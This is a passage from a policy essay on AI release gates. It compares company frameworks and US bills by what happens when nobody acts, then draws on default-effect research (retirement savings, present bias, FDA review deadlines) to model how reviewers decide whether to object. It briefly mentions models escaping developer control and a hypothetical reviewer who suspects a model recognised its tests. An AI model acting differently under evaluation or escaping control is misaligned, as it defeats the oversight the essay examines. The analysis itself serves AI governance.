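Also in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed stronger options in its *Advanced AI Framework*. Developers would have to publish their own risk assessments and engage an independent evaluator. A government agency could then act on four kinds of violation: missing reports, an unqualified or conflicted evaluator, an evaluator without enough time or access, and a finding that the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. The remedies range from fines to a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the violation. The release would still go ahead unless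 the agency acted, but a rushed evaluation would give the agency a reason to intervene, whereas OpenAI's blueprint allows the developer to deploy if the evaluation is unfinished.

As one limit on the agency, the framework suggests letting it impose remedies only by suing. For imminent catastrophic risks, the framework suggests that a temporary remedy could take effect before the court rules, then expire after a set period unless the court upholds it. If the court did nothing, an emergency block would therefore end by default and the model would become available again.

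A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and that the news site Politico published in October, would let the Commerce Department block a model only by petitioning a federal court (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the department, but the bill would not let any other agency suspend the model. After criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

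By late November, Anthropic's chief executive was calling for broader government powers. The principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which Lifland quotes, would let the government block public releases, training and internal use if they present an unacceptable risk, under "a well-defined administrative process". Amodei also suggested a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help to improve its successors. A qualified agency could lengthen the period, but if it did nothing, the wait would end on schedule.

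In the Senate, Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune, have been negotiating a bill under which companies, rather than the government, would have to go to court. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The senators had published no text by mid-September, and the extent of the government's power was still under discussion. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a related idea, under which developers would have to prove that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, but only if the commerce secretary asked them to.

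The House has its own bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. According to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, it relies mainly on transparency reports, independent audits and incident reporting, but also includes an emergency authority. Representative Ro Khanna's proposal comes closest to a government gate that blocks release by default. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reports that Khanna called for the certification of new models and a new federal agency. If certification had to come before release, a model would remain unreleased if the certifier did nothing.

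### The gates compared

The last column shows what happens if the person or body in the second column does nothing.

| Gate | Who must act | By when | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 2 (replaced February 2026) | Anthropic, to judge the model against the thresholds and add any safeguards it needs | Before release | The model waits |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3 (in force) | Anthropic, if it chooses to pause | No deadline tied to a release | The release proceeds |
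| Anthropic's research wait (experiment) | Anthropic, to extend the wait | 14 days after training | Research use begins |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025 version) | OpenAI's leadership, to accept the safeguards | Before release of a "High" capability model | The model waits |
| Google DeepMind's framework (2025 version) | An internal governance body, to accept the safety case | Before general release of a model at a critical level | The model waits |
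| US executive order (in force) | The developer, to offer access | Up to 30 days before release | The release proceeds |
| State transparency laws | The developer, to publish a report | At or before release | Releasing breaks the law |
| EU Code of Practice (in force for signatories) | The company, to accept the risks and send a report | Before release for the risks, by release for the report | The model waits inside the company |
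| OpenAI's blueprint (proposed) | CAISI, to finish its evaluation | A deadline set by law | The release proceeds |
| Anthropic's June framework (proposed options) | An agency, in one option by suing | After a violation | The release proceeds |
| Anthropic's leaked bill (proposed) | The Commerce Department, to win a court order | While the risk is imminent | The release proceeds |
| Senate draft (September 2026) | The government, to block the model | Not settled | The release proceeds |
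| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | The government, to use its emergency authority | In an emergency | The release proceeds |

Release gates hold a model back by default only where the company itself can approve the release. Outsiders have to act to stop one. Under most of the American proposals, an outsider who does nothing therefore has much the same effect, however much the proposals differ in the powers they would give an outsider who acts.

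### Speed and limited state capacity

The main argument for letting releases proceed is that the government is not ready to review them. OpenAI wants CAISI to build up its staff, computing power and credibility before it takes on new duties. This worry about capacity is reasonable. The Institute for Security and Technology itself points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, a reportable "critical" incident still had no settled definition. OpenAI also wants to protect iterative deployment, the practice of releasing models in steps and learning from each one.

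A shortage of staff does damage under either default. If models had to wait for review, an understaffed office could delay safe and useful products for months, and developers would press Congress to fund it. If models could proceed by default, the office would let through models that nobody had examined, and developers would lose little from the shortage. It is unclear which default would lead to a capable evaluator sooner, but an automatic pass removes one of the industry's reasons to want one.

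OpenAI's blueprint also protects developers from a weak evaluator in two ways. The duty to be evaluated would begin only when CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and the timeout would allow releases if capacity still fell short. The timeout could be narrower, because the blueprint has no extension clause like the one in the EU services directive, and its phrase "other constraints" does not exclude delays the developer caused.

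Competition is the other reason for speed. Lotz quotes Amodei's remark that a six-week delay is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is a strong argument against one company waiting alone, but a weaker one against a rule for all American developers, which would delay close rivals by similar amounts, though not foreign competitors. Amodei opposes a general pause partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. Lifland replies that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. They disagree mostly about the pace of development, and a 30-day release review is a small part of that disagreement.

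The slowness of government can also be a reason not to let releases proceed by default. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Requiring a slow government to approve each release delays useful models, but if releases go ahead unless the government objects, dangerous models are already out before it does.

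### Abuse of a veto

A government with the power to stop releases can use it to punish a company it dislikes. Anthropic's June framework lists safeguards against this, including a rule that the agency may act only on the listed violations and not on its own assessment of risk. Hashim (2026), who criticises the leaked bill in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, attributes it to fear of such punishment, since the company had itself been a target of what he calls a capricious executive branch. LawAI, a legal research institute, raised similar concerns when it criticised an earlier government intervention for relying on improvised and possibly unlawful authority and giving the affected company no due process. But it concluded that Congress should legislate as soon as possible, because a government without a clear power to block releases may improvise one.

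Courts can limit abuse under either default, but the default determines who has to go to court and who bears the delay, even if the verdict is the same. Suppose a case takes 60 days. Under Anthropic's leaked bill, people could use the model while the government tried to prove its case. Under the Senate draft, the company could lose 60 days of sales while it tried to prove the government wrong, unless the court suspended the block in the meantime.

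The leaked bill would make it even harder for the government to act. Hashim reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the independent evaluators. It would also have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the bill does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. This omission is probably less serious than it sounds, because Commerce would already have had to prove a grave and imminent risk, but it could still matter in a close case.

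### Irreversible harm and developers who judge themselves

One argument for making models wait before release is that some harm cannot be undone. Anthropic chose the four risks in its June framework (biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research) partly because the harm would be "severe, difficult to reverse". If that is right, a remedy applied after release will sometimes come too late, especially if someone must first show that the danger is imminent. The framework's temporary block partly addresses this, because it could take effect before the court had ruled. The waiting period would have a greater downside for ordinary models, since most releases presumably cause no catastrophe and users would have to wait for their benefits.

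The second argument is about who decides. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to Senate leaders that companies cannot set their own safety rules. They argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow, and that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. The companies accept part of this argument. OpenAI writes that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must determine the rules, but it would leave each deployment decision to the developer. Under that arrangement, a government could set sensible rules and still depend on the developer's reading of its own test results, which may be optimistic.

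Independent evaluators could correct that reading, provided the developer cannot choose a lenient evaluator. In its June framework, Anthropic warned of "evaluator shopping" and suggested licences, public ratings and random assignment as remedies. The leaked bill had no licences or standards. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Hashim, predicts that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Lifland expects disputes over blocking releases no matter who decides, because the science of assessing these risks is immature, but would still rather have the government decide than trust companies to weigh the risks of their own products.

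The protection an outside evaluator gives also depends on which kinds of doubt count under the rules. Suppose the two doubtful reviewers from the hypothetical ten-day review worked for an independent evaluator. Under the leaked bill, the reviewer who saw a few odd chemistry answers would probably have nothing to report, because she could not call the risk imminent. The reviewer who needed several more weeks would have even less basis for a report. Under the June framework, he could state that he had not had time for a proper evaluation, and the agency could act on that statement alone.

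## Effort, attention and delay: what it costs to object

Even where the rules take a reviewer's doubts into account, she has to raise them, which takes more work than staying silent. Economists treat this extra work as a cost of departing from the default and, given a figure for it, can calculate how many decisions will follow the default.

### The range in which the default decides

Let *D* be how much better a reviewer thinks it would be to halt a release than to let it proceed. *D* is negative if she favours the release. Let *c* be what it costs her to depart from the default, measured on the same scale. Like the subscribers whose payment cards changed, she departs from the default only if she expects to gain more than *c* by it:

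Default proceed: the release stops if *D* > *c*

Default halt: the release stops if *D* > −*c*

The default therefore decides every case in which *D* lies between −*c* and *c*.

Suppose the reviewer sees many models, and her *D* follows a normal distribution with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, so she favours release more often than not. If departing from the default were no burden (*c* = 0), she would stop 31% of releases under either rule. Now let *c* be 0.3. Under default proceed, she stops a release only if *D* exceeds 0.3, which is 0.8 standard deviations above her average, so 21% of releases stop. Under default halt, *D* only has to exceed −0.3, which is 0.2 standard deviations above her average, so 42% stop. The table repeats the calculation for other values of *c*.

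| Cost of departing from the default (*c*) | Releases stopped, default proceed | Releases stopped, default halt | Decided by the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 34% | 7% |
| 0.3 | 21% | 42% | 21% |
| 0.6 | 14% | 54% | 40% |
| 1.0 | 7% | 69% | 62% |

These results depend on how many cases are close calls. If the reviewer saw only models she considered clearly safe, with an average *D* of −3, the default would determine the outcome in only 0.3% of cases at a cost of 0.3.

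With *c* at 0.3, default proceed lets through about 10 releases in 100 that she would rather have stopped, while default halt holds back about 11 that she would rather have let through. By her own estimate, the loss from each mistake is less than 0.3, so none is serious. But she bears *c* herself, in evenings and goodwill, while most of the harm or benefit of a release falls on other people. If she gives their interests only half weight against her own time, a *c* of 0.3 has the same effect as a *c* of 0.6, and the default determines the outcome in 40% of cases.

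In the table, objecting and approving also take equal effort, which is unlikely in practice. If the effort is 1 for objecting and 0.1 for approving, the reviewer stops 7% of releases under default proceed and 34% under default halt. If effort didn't matter, she would stop 31%, which is close to the default halt figure and far above the default proceed figure.

### What people's inaction reveals about the cost

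Nobody seems to have measured *c* for release reviewers, but economists have estimated it for retirement savers. In *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, Choukhmane (2025) found that a switching cost of about $250 could explain how American employees respond to automatic enrolment. Earlier estimates were much higher. The paper's 2019 draft cites a minimum of more than $1,000 from the economist Stefano DellaVigna and an average of about $2,000 from *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans* (Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov, 2015).

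The estimates differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about what employees lose by waiting. An employee who doesn't join a plan this year misses the employer's matching contributions, which can be worth over $1,000. If that loss were permanent, only a very large obstacle to signing up could explain why so many people don't. But employees can join later and save more. In the draft's data, the median employee hired under opt-in had caught up after three years with the total contributions of the median employee enrolled automatically. Waiting had cost them little, so a small obstacle was enough to make them wait.

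Choukhmane checked this explanation with a version of the model that did not let employees change their contribution after their first few months in a job. Using only data from employees' first year in the job, the normal model gave a cost of $226 and this version gave $752. Age differences also fit the explanation. Among employees who were saving, those in their twenties were 20 percentage points more likely to stay at the default rate than those approaching retirement, who had little time left to make up for it.

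A release reviewer's silence is hard to interpret without knowing whether she will get another chance to object. If the company plans to release a model to a few hundred testers and review it again before a wider launch, she can reasonably stay silent at the first review and save her effort for the second. She has no such reason to wait if the company is about to publish the model's weights. If reviewers with serious doubts stay silent in that case, either objecting must take a lot of effort or something else, such as fear of blame, must be holding them back.

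The $250 is the figure that makes simulated employees behave most like real ones. It includes the trouble of paying attention and working out how much to save, as well as filling in the form. The draft's model failed a formal statistical test, as such models often do, partly because it overestimated how many employees would save just enough to get the full employer match.

Still, one finding favours the effort of opting out over some rival explanations. At 86 firms that raised an already high default contribution rate, participation fell. People who treat the default as an anchor should have moved towards the higher rate. If opting out takes effort, some employees who would have tolerated 3% will make that effort to avoid 6%.

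### Working out the alternative

In a payroll experiment in Afghanistan, the effort of thinking was a bigger obstacle than the effort of switching. Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, worked with the country's largest mobile phone operator and assigned 949 employees to savings plans by open lottery. By default, the company paid 5% of salary into a savings account for half of the employees and nothing for the rest, and employees in either group could ask to switch. Some also received a bonus of 25% or 50% on their savings.

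Two months later, employees who had started at 5% were 40 percentage points more likely to be saving. The default had about as much influence as the 50% bonus. Because the lottery set the starting rate, employees had no reason to treat it as advice, and they could change it with a single call, email or text message to the personnel department.

The researchers then tried to get employees to reconsider their rate. They sent text messages giving the employee's current rate and the number to call to change it, and 6 of the 224 recipients switched. A telephone survey about their finances led 3 of 441 employees to switch. Only the offer of a consultation made much difference. In the consultation, someone from the personnel department could calculate how much the employee would end up with under different rates. Of the 469 employees assigned to receive this offer, 54 (11.5%) switched, and 47 of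 them had asked for help with the calculation.

People who were already thinking of switching may have been more likely to ask for the calculation, so those 47 cases do not prove that it changed their minds. Nearly nine in ten of those assigned to the offer did not switch. Some may have had good reasons, since employees who had kept the default most often said they could not afford to save, did not want to take part or were satisfied with their rate.

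But the default had probably kept many others from saving who would have chosen to if asked. Of the 161 employees who started at zero with no bonus, only one signed up in the first two pay periods. When the company required everyone to decide at the end of the six-month trial, about a third of that group chose to save, still without a bonus.

If release reviewers are similar, emailing them a reminder of Friday's deadline would change fewer decisions than having an engineer offer to rerun the chemistry conversations that looked odd. Most reviewers presumably know how to object, but they may not know whether anything is worth objecting to, and most of the effort goes into finding out.

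### Objecting tomorrow

People can also intend to depart from a default and never do so. Beshears and colleagues report that in a 2001 survey at a large American employer, 68% of employees felt they were saving too little and 24% planned to save more soon, but only 3% did.

Blumenstock and colleagues explain such delays with a model by the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. In the model, a present-biased person gives full weight to what happens today but multiplies everything later by a factor *b*, which is less than 1. Suppose an objection costs *c* in effort, and each day without one causes a loss of *L*. Objecting today costs *c*. Objecting tomorrow costs *c* + *L*, but because all of that lies in the future, it feels like only *b*(*c* + *L*). A reviewer who expects to act tomorrow therefore postpones if

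*b*(*c* + *L*) < *c*, which is the same as *L* < *c*(1 − *b*)/*b*

With *c* = 10 and *b* = 0.7, the threshold is about 4.3. If the daily loss is 2, objecting today feels like a loss of 10 and objecting tomorrow feels like a loss of 8.4, so the reviewer waits. The next day, she makes the same comparison and waits again. After six days, the losses from delay total 12, more than the 10 from objecting, although each postponement looked sensible when she made it. A reviewer with no present bias (*b* = 1) would have objected on the first day.

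The Afghan experiment gives this account some support. Employees who showed little or no present bias in a test with real money were less likely to have stayed at the default. The difference between the 10th and 90th percentiles of present bias was 9 percentage points, so present bias probably explains only part of the default effect.

The researchers also offered some employees an immediate consultation and others one a week later. If people like to put off mental effort, the later one should have been more popular. It was more popular, by 79% to 73%, but the difference could be due to chance. The gap was larger among present-biased employees, but that result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for more employee characteristics.

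A reviewer at a release gate may see no harm in postponing an objection. An objection on day nine stops a launch on day eleven just as well as one on day two, so the daily loss from waiting is close to zero and even a slight present bias leads to delay. With *b* at 0.95, the reviewer postpones whenever the daily loss is below about 0.5.

On day ten she can no longer tell herself that she will object tomorrow, but she is still biased toward the present. Because the effort comes today and the benefit comes later, she objects only if stopping the release is worth more than *c*/*b*, or about 14.3, even though she should object whenever it is worth more than 10. It may also be too late to object by then. If the tests take three days, she had to start them by day eight, and the company's calendar probably shows only the deadline on day ten.

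The timeout rule then turns the postponement into a decision. If unfinished reviews count in favour of release, as under OpenAI's proposal for government evaluations, a reviewer who meant to object on day ten is counted as approving on day eleven. If they count against release, a satisfied colleague who forgot to sign has in effect refused.

A delayed approval is probably easier to fix than a delayed objection. A product team waiting for a colleague's signature will remind him, and he can sign in a minute. Nobody will remind a reviewer to raise an objection that only she knows about, and the people who would most want her to raise it may be members of the public who have never heard of the model.

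### Two seconds and ten days

Time pressure can make defaults much stronger, at least when people have almost no time to decide. White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, gave participants a ten-cent bonus and asked whether they would donate it to charity. The default was either to donate it or to keep it. Some participants had two seconds to decide, while others could take as long as they liked.

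The paper pools the results of all its experiments, which had 2,359 participants in total. When participants had two seconds to decide, 78% donated if donating was the default and 33% if it was not. When they had more time, 61% donated if it was the default and 51% if it was not, so the default effect fell from 45 percentage points to 10.

Two seconds is hardly enough to read a question and move a mouse, so some people may have ended up with the default because they couldn't click in time. Participants given two seconds did not report feeling much more rushed than the others, which counts against this explanation but does not rule it out. They also had little reason to think hard, with ten cents at stake.

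White and colleagues cite two earlier studies of slower decisions, neither of which found that time affected whether people followed the default. In one, about light bulbs, quick deciders took around 20 seconds and slow ones around a minute. In the other, about hotel amenities, both groups took close to five minutes. A release reviewer with ten days will not necessarily follow the default more than one with twenty.

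The effect of a time limit may depend on how the time available compares with the time the alternative requires. Ten days is plenty for three of the five reviewers in the hypothetical case, who need only an afternoon to confirm that they are satisfied. The reviewer who suspects that the model recognised its tests needs several weeks to find out, so ten days is too short for him, just as two seconds was too short for a participant still reaching for the mouse.

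A deadline may strengthen the default effect more when people don't know about it. In the largest experiment, the default effect under the two-second limit was 65 percentage points for participants who didn't know about the limit and 46 for those who did. A company that brings a launch forward without telling its reviewers might produce a similar effect, although no experiment has tested this over days.

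### Attention to one model at the expense of another

A reviewer who has ten days may not spend them on the file. In an experiment reported in *Defaults and Attention*, Caplin and Martin (2017) found that when the default was a good option, some people accepted it hastily, with little regard for whether it suited them. Caplin and Martin call this "dropping out". The resulting mistakes could completely cancel the benefit of having a good default. The paper also shows that dropping out can be rational if attention takes effort.

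A company's good safety record could encourage reviewers to skim. If the last twelve models passed review and caused no trouble, a busy reviewer has good reason to expect that the thirteenth is fine too, and may not read its file closely. She will usually be right, but the company holds the review to find the exception, and she is no more likely to read that model's file carefully than any other.

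Managers might respond by pressing reviewers to concentrate. Altmann, Grunewald and Radbruch (2022), in *Interventions and Cognitive Spillovers*, tested the effect of directing people's attention by giving participants a decision with a default and a background task that competed for their attention. When the researchers steered attention to the decision, participants followed the default less often and chose better, but they did worse on the background task, and the gains and losses cancelled out. The losses were largest when the choices were complex and when participants had fewer mental resources to spare. Bachler, Erhart and Holzknecht (2023) re-examined the findings in *Replication Report on Altmann et al. (2022)* and judged them robust.

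Release reviewers also have other work. If the company insists that they study one model more closely, they may spend less time reviewing the next model or monitoring one already released. The company would see the better review but might never connect it with a problem in another model.

Inattention to a default can be useful for the same reason. Altmann and colleagues found in *The Double Dividend of Attention-Releasing Policies* that good defaults improved the decision they applied to and, by freeing attention, people's other decisions too. This is compatible with the dropping-out result, which concerns only how well people handle the decision that has the default. A company could reasonably let minor updates proceed by default so that its reviewers have more time for a new model. It would then depend heavily on whoever decides which updates are minor, because reviewers would no longer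 check those updates.

### Drug approvals before a deadline

The evidence described so far comes from savers and volunteers in experiments, but researchers have also studied professional reviewers under deadlines. By default, a new drug stays off the US market until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. A 1992 law set deadlines for the agency's reviews and tied them to the fees that drug companies pay. If the agency failed to review nine in ten drugs on time, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in funding for staff.

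Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, examined 1,034 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 1950 and 2008. A law gave the FDA a six-month deadline for reviewing urgently needed drugs. A drug still under review was then about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month the approval rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. Before the law, approvals did not peak in the sixth month. For other drugs, when the deadline moved from twelve months to ten, the peak in approvals also moved from the twelfth month to the tenth, although the drop after the tenth month was not statistically significant.

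Carpenter and colleagues also found that these hurried approvals were followed by safety problems more often. In a sample of 337 drugs from the years with deadlines, those approved in the last two months before the deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the label used for serious dangers, and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. The researchers suggest that the agency neglected the final stages of review, when it settles a drug's label and decides how to communicate its risks.

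The FDA disputed an earlier version of this claim, from a related analysis in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the agency was preparing a rebuttal. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli formally replied to the 2012 paper in *Time Enough for Safety*. They found clear errors in the data and objected that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. After they corrected both, the link between deadlines and later safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant".

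The link to safety is unproven. Few drugs leave the market for safety reasons, so a handful of errors in the records could change that result considerably. The bunching of approvals at the deadlines is more convincing, because it moved when Congress changed one of them.

The sample contains only approved drugs, so it can't show whether the deadlines led the FDA to approve drugs it would otherwise have refused or only to approve the same drugs sooner. The FDA can also meet a deadline by refusing a drug, which means the deadlines push reviewers towards a decision but not necessarily towards approval.

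A launch date at an AI company would push reviewers more strongly toward approval, because both a refusal and an unfinished review would mean missing it. Suppose, in the cost model, that the gate defaults to halt, approving costs the reviewer 0.3 as before, and missing the launch date costs her 0.5 in complaints and extra meetings. She now approves whenever *D* is below 0.2, which includes some models that she would rather hold back. With the same distribution of *D*, the share of releases that stop falls from 42% to 24%. That is close to the 21% under default proceed, so the gate would work almost as if it defaulted to proceed.

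### What an objection takes

For the five reviewers with ten days, most of *c* would be working time. Suppose the gate defaults to proceed and the company accepts only objections that demonstrate a problem. The table gives invented but plausible hours for the fourth reviewer, who noticed the odd chemistry answers.

| Task | Hours to assent | Hours to object |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the chemistry conversations to see if the problem recurs | 0 | 14 |
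| Writing up the evidence | 0 | 4 |
| Meeting the product team and the manager | 0 | 4 |
| Answering their replies | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 0 | 24 |

She thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the problem is real. If it is, she would give 100 hours of her own time to see the launch halted. If it isn't, she values a halt at minus 10 hours. On average, a halt is worth 12 hours to her (0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 10). That is less than 24, so the basic model predicts that she will stay silent.

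She can do better by running the tests first and writing the objection only if they confirm the problem. The tests take 14 hours. One time in five, they confirm it, and she spends another 10 hours writing the objection and obtains a halt worth 100 hours. The average return is 18 hours (0.2 × 90), which is 4 more than the tests take, so a reviewer without present bias would start on day one.

If she is present-biased, with *b* at 0.7, the return of 18 hours feels like 12.6, which is less than the 14 hours of testing she would have to start now. Starting tomorrow still looks worthwhile, because the testing and the return are then both in the future and she discounts them equally. She therefore plans to start tomorrow, and makes the same plan every day until it is too late to finish. The company releases the model without anyone having rerun the conversations, although she believed throughout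 that somebody should.

The outcome would change if the company accepted as an objection a two-hour note that described the odd results and asked for two more weeks. Her present bias might still lead her to put the note off, but she could write it on day ten. The 12 hours that a halt is worth to her would feel like 8.4, which is still far more than the two hours of work. The fifth reviewer needs such a rule even more, because no amount of work would give him proof within ten days.

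Under default halt, the three satisfied reviewers would have to make the effort to depart from the default. If they only have to sign, that effort is negligible. If each of them must write a detailed defence of the release, they may put it off too, which would delay the release of a safe model.

Companies have a reason to make objections hard to raise. If a one-line objection could stop a launch, reviewers might object over every passing worry and delay launches by weeks. A 24-hour burden discourages weak objections, but it favors reviewers who have time to spare as well as those who are right. In this example, it discourages a reviewer who sees a one in five chance of a serious problem and could have checked for it with 14 hours of tests.

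## Implied endorsement: what the default tells the reviewer

Even if objecting took no time, a reviewer might stay silent because she takes the default as advice. She may reason that whoever set it probably had a reason and may have seen results she has not, so the default is probably right and her doubts are probably mistaken. This reasoning fails if that person chose the default out of habit, knows less than she does, or wants something different.

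### Reading a default as advice

McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein studied how people infer recommendations from defaults in *Recommendations implicit in policy defaults* (2006). A later replication with 602 Americans, *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, reproduced all three studies. In the first, people who were more willing to donate their own organs were also more likely to think that others should donate and that enrolment should be the default. In the other two, people used the default that policy makers had set for organ donation or a retirement plan to infer what the policy makers preferred for themselves and what they thought others should do. The inference is reasonable, since people do seem to favour defaults that match their own views.

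Some people also act on the endorsement they infer from a default. Krijnen, Tannenbaum and Fox (2017), in *Choice architecture 2.0*, cite a field study in which about a third of the employees who stayed in a default retirement plan said they did so because they believed it was recommended. The true share may be lower, because people who had never got round to choosing might give the same reason afterwards.

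Employers can also give advice by accident. The economists Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi raised retirement saving by letting employees commit to saving more later, but they offered this only to people who had already declined to save more right away. When John Beshears and colleagues offered "now" and "later" together, contributions fell. Krijnen and colleagues suggest that employees may have concluded that their employer did not think saving was urgent, and a follow-up laboratory experiment supported this explanation. A release form could have a similar effect if it offered "raise before launch" next to "log for follow-up after launch". The reviewer who saw the odd chemistry answers might conclude that such concerns can usually wait.

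### When a default is worth following

A default is good advice only if the person who set it is well informed and wants what the decision maker wants. Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2013), in *Incentives and Information as Driving Forces of Default Effects*, put this into a model in which the setter's payoff is

*U*ₛ = *μU* + *b*

Here *U* is the decision maker's payoff, *μ* is how much the setter cares about it, and *b* is the setter's private gain, which varies by option. If *μ* is high enough, the setter does best by choosing the default that her information supports. If *μ* is low enough, she chooses the default that serves her private interest regardless of what she knows, so a rational decision maker learns nothing from it. For values in between, a default that goes against her private interest is more informative than one that serves it, because she would choose it only if her information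 supported it.

An experiment tested the model on 288 people, mostly students. In each of 50 rounds, one person set a default and another decided whether a set of nine cards had more red or more black cards. The setter received a hint that was right 80% of the time. The decision maker saw two or five of the cards and could reject the default with an extra click. Decision makers always earned money for a correct answer. Some setters also earned money when the decision maker answered correctly, while others earned it only when the decision maker answered "red". In a mixed version, half the setters had each incentive, and decision makers did not know which kind they faced.

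| Setter's interests | Default matched the setter's hint | Decision maker accepted the default |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the decision maker's | 98% | 90% |
| Mixed | 75% | 74% |
| Wanted "red" regardless | 56% | 58% |

A decision maker who ignored the default would still have agreed with it about half the time by coincidence, so the 58% for almost worthless defaults is not as high as it looks. Cases where the default contradicted the person's own cards are a better test. In those cases, people with weak evidence accepted about 20% of the defaults from setters who only wanted "red", when the model predicted close to none. Those whose own information was nearly as good as the setter's lost money by accepting them.

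The strength of a person's own evidence matters as much as the setter's motives. For someone who sees three black cards and two red ones, "black" has a 69% chance of being right. If a setter with the same interests makes "red" the default, the chance of red rises from 31% to 64%, so it makes sense to accept the default. With four black cards and one red, the chance of red is only 20% even after the default, so it makes sense to opt out. Participants with strong evidence almost always did so. The fourth reviewer, who has a few odd answers that may be due to chance, is closer to the person with three black cards.

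Her managers, who want to launch but presumably also want to avoid a disaster, are closest to the mixed setters. In the mixed version, if selfish setters always chose "red" and the others followed their hints, the person with three black cards should have put the chance of red at only 40% after seeing a "red" default, too low to justify following it. A "black" default would have been as informative as one from a fully trustworthy setter. By the same logic, reviewers should learn less from "proceed" than from "halt" when the people who set the default stand to gain from a launch.

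People follow defaults only partly because they treat them as advice. *Communicating through Defaults* (Altmann, Falk and Grunewald, 2025) reports that people followed defaults more often than equally informative advice. The Afghan savings lottery also suggests that defaults do more than advise, since the default there recommended nothing.

The pooled studies also suggest that endorsement matters. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how strongly each default would come across as a recommendation, from 0 to 2. Each extra point was associated with a 0.32 increase in *d*, so the effect of a default rated 2 would be 0.64 larger than that of one rated 0. That difference is almost as large as the average effect. But the coders were guessing what participants had thought, and they agreed with each other only moderately. The ratings also explained little of the variation between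 studies. Defaults that came across as the status quo had larger effects by a similar amount. The ease of opting out made no measurable difference, perhaps because few of the studies varied it.

### Distrust

Suspicion of the person who set a default can weaken its effect or reverse it. *The Skeptical Shopper* (Brown and Krishna, 2004) found in two experiments that the size and direction of the effect depended on whether shoppers thought about the seller's motives and what they concluded. A customer who finds an expensive upgrade already added to an order may remove it because the seller chose it. Some defaults show only how the setter benefited. *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, in Behavioral Scientist, points out that Google is the default search engine in several browsers partly because it pays for the position.

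One case outside the laboratory comes from the Netherlands, where the lower house of parliament narrowly passed a bill in 2016 to make everyone an organ donor unless they objected. In the month after the vote, about 40 times as many people as usual registered as non-donors. Krijnen and colleagues think that many of them saw the bill as coercion. Some may have wanted to record a refusal before the law treated silence as consent. But that would not explain why some registered donors withdrew their consent, since the bill would not have changed their status.

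Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017), in *On the Misplaced Politics of Behavioural Policy Interventions*, found that people's approval of behavioural policies depended on whether they agreed with the politics of the sponsor or the goal. But someone can distrust or disapprove of a default and still leave it in place.

If a company changed its gate's default from "halt" to "proceed" a week before an important launch, reviewers would have an obvious reason to ask why, and some might object more readily than under the old default. If the default had been "proceed" for years, fewer reviewers would probably think about the motive, because people look for explanations mainly when something changes.

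### What a launch date reveals

Reviewers can also interpret whatever creates a working default as a recommendation. When they see an announced launch date, a finished press release or a draft approval that lacks only signatures, they can tell that management expects them to approve the release.

To judge whether that expectation is good evidence, a reviewer needs to know whether management would have acted differently if the model had looked dangerous. Perhaps management set the date only after a month of outside testing and a trial with a few hundred customers, and would have postponed if either had gone badly. The date then reflects information that the five reviewers lack, and a reviewer with weak doubts should take it seriously. If management chose the date before anyone had tested the model, the date is no evidence of how the tests went. Neither is a draft approval that an assistant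 prepares for every model to save time.

The fourth reviewer puts the chance that the chemistry problem is real at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose management has run extra tests that would catch a real problem three times in four, and would not have announced a date if the tests had caught one. The announcement cuts her odds to 1 to 16, or about 6%. She earlier valued a halt at 100 hours if the problem is real and minus 10 if not, which makes a halt worthwhile only if the chance of a real problem is above 9%, so she would be right to stay silent even if objecting took no effort.

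### When each side relies on the other

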